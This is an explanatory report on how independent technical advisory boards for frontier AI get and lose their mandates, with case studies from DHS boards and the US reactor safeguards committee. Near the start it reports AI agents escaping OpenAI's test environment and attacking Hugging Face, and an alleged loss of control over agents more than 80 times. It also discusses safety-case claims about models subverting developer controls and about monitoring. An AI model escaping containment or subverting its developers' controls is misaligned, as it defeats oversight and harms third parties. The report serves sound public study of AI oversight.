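# Independent technical advisory boards for frontier AI: how they get their mandate and how it changes

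## What is an independent technical advisory board, and how does it differ from a regulator or an auditor?

An independent technical advisory board is a standing group of outside experts that examines a hazardous activity and advises the public authority that decides on it. Governments have set up such boards in nuclear safety, biology, spaceflight, medicine and environmental regulation. A typical board, the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by law on reactor hazards and "the adequacy of proposed safety standards", according to the NRC's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The Commission then decides. The operator is whoever runs the hazardous activity, the regulator is the authority with legal power over the operator, and a board's remit, or mandate, is what it has to examine, with which powers and for whom.

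Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its operator is the developer, the company that trains them. Outside oversight became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. California sued in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

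### Four tests

Plenty of bodies call themselves independent, or expert, or advisory. A board in the strict sense passes four tests:

1. It stands permanently. Members come and go, but the body stays, so it can hold this year's assurances from an operator against last year's. A commission that dissolves after one report cannot.
2. Its members sit there because of what they know about the technology, and they do not represent a country, an industry or a party.
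3. They are financially independent of the operator: no salary, shares, consultancy or grant.
4. It advises an authority that keeps the decision. The board has no approval power, meaning the power to permit or forbid an activity.

An advisory board leaves the decision to an authority, even though its members understand the subject best. The usual justification is that "safe enough" depends partly on costs, benefits and who bears the risk, which engineering does not settle, and that whoever decides should answer to courts and elected governments. Experts who issue a permit also gain a reason to defend it later. The drawback is that the authority can ignore the board's advice.

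### Who holds what

The operator has the information, the regulator has the power, and the board has expertise and a reputation. None of them gets far alone.

An authority that does not know what a company's records contain has trouble asking for the right ones, even if it has the power to demand them. California's dispute with OpenAI illustrates this problem for regulators, although a state attorney general enforces general law and is not a specialised AI regulator. The California Attorney General can issue subpoenas and go to court, but he alleges that his subpoenas produced little beyond public information, the company's own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In September it also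 published a framework for disclosing such incidents (Reuters in the Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

Full disclosure would not solve this either. In July 2026, a UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Experts also need time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. This account comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

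A board supplies specialists who can understand an operator's technical file and will still be there to review the next one. Its opinions carry weight only through its reputation. A regulator can overrule the board, but must then explain why its own judgement is better than that of named specialists with nothing to gain. It can also cite the board's advice to defend an unpopular decision. The operator benefits too, because a favourable opinion from people it does not pay is more credible than one from a contractor. The arrangement fails if the operator withholds documents or the regulator stops sending the board questions.

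### From referral to reply

Procedures vary between boards, but most business usually follows a similar route. Suppose a developer wants to let a new model write and run code inside the company, and the law requires the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case might include claims like those that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research is testing at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the claims that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

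The regulator refers the case to the board with a question and a deadline. "Would the monitoring catch an attempt?" calls for a much narrower answer than "Is this safe?", so some boards can also start reviews without a referral.

A few members who know the subject then read the file and list what is missing, such as the raw logs behind a summary or test runs the developer left out. The board normally has no power to demand this material, so it asks the developer for it. If the developer refuses, the board asks the regulator to use its powers to get it.

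At the meeting, the developer's engineers present their argument, the regulator's staff present their own analysis, and the board members question both. Discussions of trade secrets and security details need a closed session, but the rest can be public. The American reactor committee opens most of its meetings to the public, and anyone may ask to make a statement.

Afterwards the members agree on a letter with their conclusions and recommendations, and those who disagree add their reasons. They address it to the head of the authority, because the authority, not the developer, is their client. If the authority has a duty to respond, it must accept or reject each recommendation by a deadline and give reasons. Otherwise it can ignore the letter. The regulator then decides, and only its order, including anything it adopted from the letter, binds the developer.

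### A company's own committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee superficially resembles an advisory board but has more power. When OpenAI founded it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and chief executive Sam Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a model's release (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

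The restructuring of October 2025 gave the company its own board, but the committee stayed with the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The state attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring obtained some protections. The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), though he has "full observation rights" at its meetings (Fortune, 2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

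The committee has used an authority that an advisory board lacks. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. The public does not know which models were involved or why the committee requested the delays.

The committee still fails two of the tests. It answers to the Foundation's board and advises no public authority. It also belongs to an institution whose wealth depends on the operator's, because the Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI that Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. The committee's members are part-time and depend on briefings from management. In September 2026, the same critics found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

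That month the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government and researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). His appointment strengthens the committee's technical expertise. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee cannot provide that verification by itself if its evidence stays inside the company.

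### Auditors and evaluators

An auditor checks conduct against a standard someone else wrote, and an evaluator tests the system itself. A board can tell the authority that the standard is wrong, which is not normally part of either job.

The other difference is who sets the terms. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors, including time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An advisory board might well have less access.

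But OpenAI decides where that access ends. Apollo's assessors must involve the company before having substantive conversations with employees who haven't been pre-approved, and no assessor can read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In a useful concession to Apollo, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. However honest and capable the assessors may be, they lack a regulator that could order OpenAI to give them more access.

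### Scientific panels and forums

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in 2025, easily passes the test of expertise. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They do not examine individual developers' safety cases, and no authority waits for their advice before granting a licence. It is also unclear whether the panel is permanent, since the Assembly may reconsider its terms at a review during the session that opens in 2027.

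The Assembly requires candidates to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had recommended a stricter approach, with a core committee of experts who have no direct ties to industry or government, and separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. This design keeps technical judgement separate from representing interests, which is a stakeholder forum's job.

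The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report went to the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum for governments and other interested parties, in Geneva that month. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This finding is about the whole field, so a regulator assessing a single model would still need someone to examine that model. The EU's scientific panel on AI, which can send formal warnings of systemic risk to the EU's AI Office, is closer to an advisory board.

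### The bodies side by side

The table also includes the regulator and the accident investigation board, which investigates what caused an accident. Those two rows, like the ones for boards and evaluators, describe the common pattern, and individual bodies depart from it. The funding terms for the UN bodies come from the UN General Assembly, and those for OpenAI's committee come from Not For Private Gain.

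| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | What it sees | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical advisory board | The authority it advises, or the government | Public funds | The operator's file, plus whatever it requests and gets | Nothing from the operator; a reasoned reply from the authority where a duty to respond exists |
| Regulator | Government or legislature | Taxes, or fees on operators | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Compliance, through licences, orders and penalties |
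| Outside evaluator or auditor | Usually the operator, by contract | The operator or the evaluator's own funders | What the contract allows | Nothing |
| Accident investigation board | Government | Public funds | Records, physical evidence and witnesses, after an accident | Often evidence and testimony, but not the changes it recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI, which must give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs | Management's briefings and reports | Safety measures, up to halting a release |
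| Stakeholder forum (UN Global Dialogue) | Nobody appoints participants; the Assembly's president names two co-chairs | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The panel's report and what participants bring | Nothing |
| Scientific assessment panel (UN panel on AI) | The UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Existing research | Nothing |

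### Mandate drift

A table like this one is accurate only for a given date, because mandates can drift. Mandate drift is a change over time in what a board covers or does, compared with its founding remit. OpenAI's committee is not a board, but its move from making recommendations to delaying releases within four months is an example of widening. The American reactor committee's mandate has narrowed since a 2025 executive order required the committee to reduce its functions to the legal minimum, although the Commission may still refer extra duties to it.

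Drift can also change what a board works on without changing how much work it has, for instance when a board founded to judge new designs ends up spending its meetings on the ageing of old ones. Sometimes a legislature or an executive rewrites the remit openly. At other times the remit stays the same but the questions referred to the board change, and only comparing the founding document with the board's letters will reveal the drift.

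## Where does a board's remit come from, and what must it settle?

How easily a board's remit can drift, or the board itself can disappear, depends on the document that set it up. Governments mostly use one of four kinds of document.

| Instrument | Who can amend it | Who can end it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature | Until repeal, unless the law sets an end date |
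| Executive order with a charter | The president (order) and the department head (charter) | The president, or the department head if no order or law requires the board | Until someone revokes it; US charters usually run for two years at a time |
| Ministerial terms of reference | The minister | The minister or a successor | As long as ministers want it |
| Contract or voluntary accord | The parties, by agreement | Usually any party, on the agreed terms | The contract's term; an accord lasts while its signatories keep to it |

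A remit set by statute is the hardest kind to change, because a legislature has to vote. The American reactor committee has had a statutory remit since 1957. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at US nuclear weapons sites, also has one. But legislatures rarely revisit a remit, so a drafting mistake can last for decades. Legislation also created the EU's scientific panel on AI, but a European Commission implementing regulation sets its working rules.

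An executive order is much quicker than a statute. The details then go into a charter, which sets up the board and states its remit but ranks below a statute. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem did not need a vote in Congress when she renewed the charter of her department's general advisory council in March 2025. The renewal cut the council from 40 members to 35 and moved all members to three-year terms, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council*. The new charter runs until March 2027, as PolicyRisk's *Homeland Security Council Gets a Mild Makeover* (2025) notes.

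Ministerial terms of reference, common in Britain, require even less procedure. A minister can publish them on a single page, and a successor can withdraw them, without a vote in Parliament.

A contract, such as OpenAI's November agreements with its outside assessors, binds only the parties that sign it. A voluntary arrangement is looser still. According to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Developers can decline without breaking any rule, and a board that depended on such an arrangement would have nothing to review if the developers withdrew.

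### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most American boards also come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers groups that a federal agency sets up or uses for advice and that have at least one outside member. Before the committee meets, the agency must file a charter stating the committee's purpose, duties and likely cost, which official it reports to, and how often it expects to meet. The committee expires after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute sets a different lifetime. If Congress created a permanent committee, the agency must still file a new charter every two years.

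The Act requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. An agency can achieve this balance by seating an industry lobbyist opposite a campaigner, even though neither is independent. Members who represent an interest are also exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to experts the agency appoints as temporary government employees.

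Meetings are open by default. The agency announces them in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and the public can read the minutes and papers. The agency head can close a session to protect classified material or trade secrets, which might mean closing most sessions of a frontier AI board. A federal official normally has to approve each meeting and its agenda, so an agency that dislikes a question can keep the committee from discussing it.

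The Act's exemptions are fairly wide. It does not cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, or those of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. Working groups that report to a parent committee, which do much of the drafting, are generally exempt from the open-meeting rule. The Homeland Security Secretary has a separate legal power to exempt that department's committees.

### Nine matters

Complying with the Act still leaves a lot undecided. A remit has to settle nine matters. If the drafters leave one out, someone else settles it later, usually the authority, which controls the budget, or the operator, which controls the files.

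1. The remit has to define the board's subject. "AI safety" can mean anything from biased hiring software to a model that escapes its developer's control. With a definition this loose, a board tends to chase the news, and anyone it criticises can argue that the matter was never its business.
2. It needs a trigger for review, such as a new model, an incident above a certain size or a fixed interval. Otherwise the board waits for referrals, and regulators have little reason to refer the cases that embarrass them.
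3. Someone has to control the agenda. A trigger brings a case to the board, but the authority can still refer too narrow a question, unless the remit also allows self-initiated review, which the board opens without a referral.
4. Access to information should cover which documents the operator has to hand over and who enforces a refused request. California's Attorney General says he got little from OpenAI even with subpoenas. A board that has to rely on goodwill may end up reviewing summaries.
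5. For publication, the remit should name who publishes the advice, how soon, and what anyone may black out. Without such rules, the authority can sit on a critical letter until the decision is old news.
6. A duty to respond needs a deadline. If the authority can stay silent at no cost, after a few years nobody can tell which recommendations it rejected and which it forgot.
7. Appointment and removal decide who the experts are, and the rules should cover conflicts of interest. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the Defense Policy Board, re-established it by notice and chose new members. They included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in companies with Pentagon contracts, according to TAG24's *Hegseth launches revamped Defense Policy Board after firing original members*. A strict rule on financial independence would have forced a choice between the seat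 and the investments.
8. Staff and money matter because members are usually part-time. Without their own staff, they depend on analysis by the regulator's staff, which is part of what they are supposed to check. A board with no budget of its own is also easy to starve without changing a word of its remit.
9. An end date forces someone to look at the remit again, and without one a board can outlive the technology it was meant to watch. But a short term also lets an authority close a board simply by not renewing it.

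### The test of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman sent a memo ending all current memberships on the department's advisory committees. The committees affected included the Cyber Safety Review Board and the AI Safety and Security Board.

Huffman removed the boards' members that day but did not abolish the boards, and he told the members they could reapply, as The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported. Accounts often confuse dismissing the members with ending the boards. SecureWorld (2025), for example, listed the Cyber Safety Review Board among the "disbanded" bodies. The AI board formally ended on 7 March, along with seven other bodies, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal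 Advisory Committees* (2025). That notice does not list the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had a remit but no members.

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Its members came from agencies such as the FBI and from industry, among them Heather Adkins of Google and Chris Krebs of the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned two days before the memo. The board investigated major hacking incidents and recommended ways to prevent more. Its investigations covered the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 compromise of Microsoft Exchange inboxes, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

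The board had not finished its inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a China-backed hacking group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The board had opened the inquiry only in late 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Mark Montgomery, a former director of a congressional commission on cyber policy, told The Record that any slowdown of the inquiry was a problem and that losing the private-sector members could have an "operational impact".

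The AI Safety and Security Board, by contrast, gave general advice. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for it, and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named more than twenty members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. In November 2024 the department published the board's main product, a framework of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud providers and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Because the board did not investigate incidents, it left behind no unfinished inquiry like the one into Salt Typhoon, but it could no longer follow up on whether companies were using the framework.

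Neither body would have passed all four tests of an independent technical advisory board. Company executives sat on both, and the AI board's members included the heads of the developers whose models were at issue. Still, they show how little an executive order and a charter protect a board. In February 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to list unnecessary committees within 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security then consulted its committee officer and the agency that oversees federal advisory committees, and signed the termination notice on 10 March, three days after the terminations took effect. In June the Commerce Department ended its census committees under the same order without asking for public comment, according to The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025).

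Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the dismissals, arguing that the department's new leaders should be able to decide the Cyber Safety Review Board's future because the Biden administration had appointed its members. Brian Harrell, a former department official, also defended them, telling The Record that "most committees are political in nature". A former adviser to the department disagreed, writing in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the move contradicted how such committees had worked and would produce ones that told Trump what he wanted to hear.

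The dismissals had at least one precedent. Under Biden, Mayorkas had dismissed and rebuilt the Homeland Security Advisory Council, but Huffman's memo covered every committee. Green's argument is reasonable for a council that gives a secretary general policy advice. It is much weaker for a board in the middle of an investigation, because new members, if any are appointed, have to learn the case from the start. Work was put on hold indefinitely at nine committees that advise the Coast Guard on subjects such as towing safety and mariners' training, according to WorkBoat's *Trump administration dismisses members of all federal maritime advisory committees*.

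### What a statute protects

Two days after the memo, former acting National Cyber Director Kemba Walden repeated an earlier call to write the Cyber Safety Review Board into law and make it independent of the department. The dismissals suggest that a statute alone may not have protected the board's members. Many of the committees that lost their members already had a basis in statute, according to a letter to the department published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). The letter's example was an external advisory board on school safety, which Congress had required in 2022.

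The school safety board is not on the March list, which the department limited to "discretionary" committees. So the statute seems to have preserved the board but not its membership. This follows from an old default rule of American law that whoever appoints an official can also remove them, unless a statute provides otherwise.

Congress could try to limit removal to stated causes, such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* sharply limits this option. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without claiming any of the causes the law required. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

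Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who has to answer for everyone who uses it on his behalf and so must be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all three as executive power. The dissenters replied that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice.

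An advisory board does none of those three things. The Court said that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and it cited an earlier ruling that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A for-cause removal rule for a purely advisory board therefore has a better chance of surviving than the FTC's did, but its survival is far from certain. That phrase referred to investigations that help Congress legislate, and a board that advises an executive regulator is not obviously doing that. The Court also declined to define the limits of executive power.

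Under the ruling, if Congress gave a board the power to approve new AI models, its members would almost certainly become removable at will, because the board would be deciding what private companies may do. Keeping the board advisory would give its members a stronger legal position against removal, but the authority could then ignore their advice.

The decision may also affect a board indirectly, through the regulator it advises. The president can now likely remove members of dozens of multimember agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A regulator whom the president can fire over a decision is less free to follow advice the president dislikes. The Federal Reserve is the only clear exception so far. On the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*,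 citing the institution's distinct history.

Congress still has other tools, and the Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and quorums, the minimum number of members who must be present before an agency can act. These tools suit regulators better than boards. If a regulator lacks a quorum, the president loses the use of its powers, but an advisory board without one only stops giving advice, which may be what the president wanted. A statute could change this incentive by forbidding the regulator to license a model until the board has reported. An empty board would then block the government's own decisions, and developers would have a reason to demand new appointments. The drawback is that licensing would take longer, possibly much longer.

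The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in Congress in November 2026 by Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The bill covers membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would publish its criteria for choosing incidents and open investigations by majority vote, so it could start investigations itself and would have some control over its agenda. Neither account mentions a duty to respond, limits on removing members, a budget or an end date.

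The proposed board would have no regulatory or enforcement power, which should help its members if Congress ever tried to protect them from removal. But it would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the department that emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board. Walden had wanted independence from that department. The bill also has very little time left, because it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Torres or another sponsor would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

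## How did the US reactor safety committee's mandate grow, and why was it cut?

The ROOT CAUSE Act would give a new board a statutory basis. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has had one since 1957, but much of its later work was based on regulations and requests that the statute does not protect.

The committee began in 1947, before it had a statute. That year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency then in charge of nuclear technology, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller to judge the hazards of reactors. Teller called it "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop", according to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, a senior adviser on the committee's staff. In 1950 the AEC added a second committee to advise on where to put reactors, including questions such as earthquake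 risk. The two subjects overlapped, since a reactor with strong containment can stand closer to a city. The AEC merged the committees in July 1953, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*.

The merged committee reported only to the AEC, which chose what to ask the committee and who else saw its answers. The AEC was not a neutral regulator because, as Mazuzan and Walker note in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), it also had to develop nuclear weapons and encourage private industry to use nuclear energy.

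### The Fermi reactor dispute

In 1956 a consortium of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor called Fermi-1 on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fermi-1 was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, and its coolant was liquid metal. The design was far more complex than those of the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications.

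After reviewing the application and talking to the company, the committee told the AEC in an internal report that there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run without danger to the public. The committee also doubted that the company could settle the safety questions in time for its planned operating licence, and it urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeder reactors.

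The AEC had a legal duty to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed", but it did not pass on these doubts. Members of the Joint Committee learned of them around the time of congressional hearings. They also learned that the AEC's chairman planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony while his agency was still evaluating the construction permit. The AEC would give the Joint Committee a copy of the report only if the report stayed confidential. It refused to give the state of Michigan a copy, saying that it would be inappropriate to disclose internal documents.

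The AEC then issued the permit, with some justification. The company had agreed to run tests on the committee's questions, and the AEC inserted the word "conditional" to make clear that an operating licence would depend on the answers. A regulator can reasonably be more optimistic than its advisers, but nobody outside could judge whether the AEC's optimism was reasonable while the report stayed secret. A half-built reactor would also have made it harder to refuse a licence later.

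### The 1957 statute

The Joint Committee responded with legislation, which became law in September 1957. Congress' *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957) set up the committee with up to 15 members, whom the Commission appoints for four years and who choose their own chairman. It gave them these duties:

- They review "safety studies and facility license applications referred to" them, and report on them.
- They advise on the dangers of reactors, whether planned or already built, and on whether proposed safety standards are good enough.
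- They perform "such other duties as the Commission may request".

A separate section required the committee to report on every application for a commercial power reactor or a testing facility, whether or not the AEC wanted its opinion. The report became part of the application's record and was open to the public, except for classified material. The AEC also had to hold a hearing on each of these applications.

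These provisions addressed what had gone wrong over Fermi-1 by stopping the AEC from hiding an unwelcome report or skipping the committee. The AEC could still overrule the committee, and the law did not require it to explain why. Congress also left the committee's other work open with the phrase "such other duties", which could cover almost anything, so much of the mandate's later growth could happen without another vote.

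### From single plants to general problems

In the early years the committee had few written rules to check an application against. Most of the American plants running today got their licences in the 1960s and 1970s, while the AEC and its successor were still writing the regulations, so a question the committee raised about one plant could become a requirement for all of them. For example, its 1964 report on the Connecticut Yankee plant was the first to call for a study of accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the reactor. Designers of large reactors then limited how much a single rod could affect the reaction, or added a mechanical restraint.

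The committee's 1964 report on a plant at Malibu, California, was the first to raise the danger of a tsunami after an earthquake. The consultants disagreed about how high the water could rise. The committee declined to choose between their views and recommended placing the emergency power supply high enough and waterproofing it, so that the plant's safety would not depend on who was right. Opponents stopped the plant, partly over its earthquake design.

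The committee also worked on safety problems common to many plants, which regulators now call generic safety issues. While reviewing the Dresden-2 reactor in 1965, it debated whether to treat the possible failure of steel reactor vessels as a question about Dresden or about reactors in general. It approved of Dresden's construction and wrote a separate general report on the vessels, according to Nuclear News, which draws on a 1981 history by David Okrent, a longtime committee member. Separating the two questions let the committee work on generic problems without holding up each application until it had solved them.

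The committee's role grew much further over emergency cooling. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if it loses its normal coolant, an emergency system has to keep it from melting. Reactors were getting much larger in the mid-1960s, and the committee worried that a molten core could break through the containment building if emergency cooling failed. It pressed for better systems, and in 1966 General Electric proposed a second way to flood the core, while Westinghouse added tanks called accumulators.

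The committee also prodded the AEC into setting up a task force on core meltdown that year, under former committee member William Ergen. In its 1967 report, the task force was reassuring about the emergency systems but conceded that containment could fail if they did. The committee was not satisfied, and in February 1968 it called for a "vigorous program" of research into large meltdowns. The report and the committee's recommendations contributed to the AEC's decision to commission the Reactor Safety Study. That study founded probabilistic risk assessment, a way to estimate how likely an accident is from the chances of the individual failures that lead to it.

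Around the same time, the committee pushed the AEC to study emergency planning, which eventually led to a new section of the regulations. By then the committee was influencing research and rules as well as licences. Nourbakhsh works for the committee and may give it more credit than an outsider would, but the subjects of its letters make clear that its influence was widening.

### Growth after 1974

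Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. The committee moved to the NRC with its statutory duties intact, so it now advised an agency that, unlike the AEC, did not have to promote the industry. In 1977 Congress required the committee to report on reactor safety research. Congress later repealed this requirement, but the committee kept reviewing the research at the NRC's request.

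After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the committee considered how safe reactors should be. That May it recommended numerical safety goals, but warned that the numbers would be uncertain and that engineers would often have to rely on judgement. In 1980 it drafted the first set of goals itself, and the NRC later based its safety goal policy on this work.

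In the 1980s the committee shifted much of its attention from the design and construction of plants to their operation. Over time it took up fire safety, operator training, digital controls and the ageing of equipment. As plants approached the end of their original licences, the NRC, under its own regulations, also sent renewal applications to the committee. The 1957 statute does not mention renewals, so this work depended on a rule that the NRC could withdraw.

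The committee advised on nuclear waste until 1988, when the NRC set up a separate advisory committee for it, and took back much of that work when the two merged in 2008. It also took on work for other federal bodies. It reviews naval reactor designs when the Department of Energy asks and pays for it, and a 1988 law requires it to advise the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board on request, if the NRC consents.

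By 2012 the NRC described four primary purposes for the committee: to review reactor licence and renewal applications, to advise on hazards and safety standards, to start its own reviews of generic or other safety matters, and to advise on radiation protection. The list was the same when the NRC updated its page in April 2024. The 1957 text does not explicitly include self-initiated reviews or radiation protection.

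### Executive Order 14300

Some members of Congress already wanted a smaller role for the committee. In July 2023 one introduced a reform bill, according to AIP's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reform Act*. Another bill, from July 2024, would have limited which applications the committee reviews and excluded the reviews from the fees the NRC collects, according to LegiList's *HR 9199*. Neither bill became law.

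On 23 May 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reform of the NRC, which set tight deadlines for licensing. Section 4(b) required the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations. It also required the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

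The committee still has to report on new reactor applications because Congress imposed that duty in 1957 and a president cannot repeal it. The order mainly changes how much of each application the committee examines and removes work that the statute does not require.

But the statutory minimum depends partly on interpretation. The NRC defines it as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards, with anything else at the Commission's discretion. The 1957 text also covers the hazards of existing reactors. The NRC's narrower reading matters because much of the committee's work since the 1980s had concerned existing reactors.

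According to the NRC, the committee began to apply the order in June 2025, and its subcommittees now meet only when it has a specific issue to review. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* reported that the notice for the committee's November 2025 meeting on the construction permit for a nuclear plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, limited the review to novel and noteworthy issues. The committee's July 2026 report on a major rewrite of the NRC's rules for licensing, safety oversight and siting covered only the unique, novel and noteworthy aspects of five topics.

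In November 2026 the NRC published a rule to make the narrower remit part of its regulations. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The table compares the committee's work before the order with its work under the rule.

| Work | Before May 2025 | Under the November 2026 rule |
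|---|---|---|
| New reactor applications | Full review | Still compulsory, but focused on novel or noteworthy safety issues |
| Licence renewals | NRC rules require referral | Only if the Commission asks |
| Generic and emerging safety issues | The committee can open its own reviews | Emerging issues stay in scope; other work needs a request from the Commission |
| Safety research | Regular reviews | Only if the Commission asks |
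| Proposals for new rules | The committee can recommend one and get a response within 90 days | The rule removes this authority |
| Emergency response outside the plant, and physical security | Could come up in reviews | Outside the scope of reviews |

The Commission had to respond within 90 days, but only to the committee's proposals for new rules. The 1957 statute has no such deadline, so the NRC could remove it by changing its own regulations. The exclusion of emergency planning is also striking, because the committee had pressed the AEC to take it seriously in 1966.

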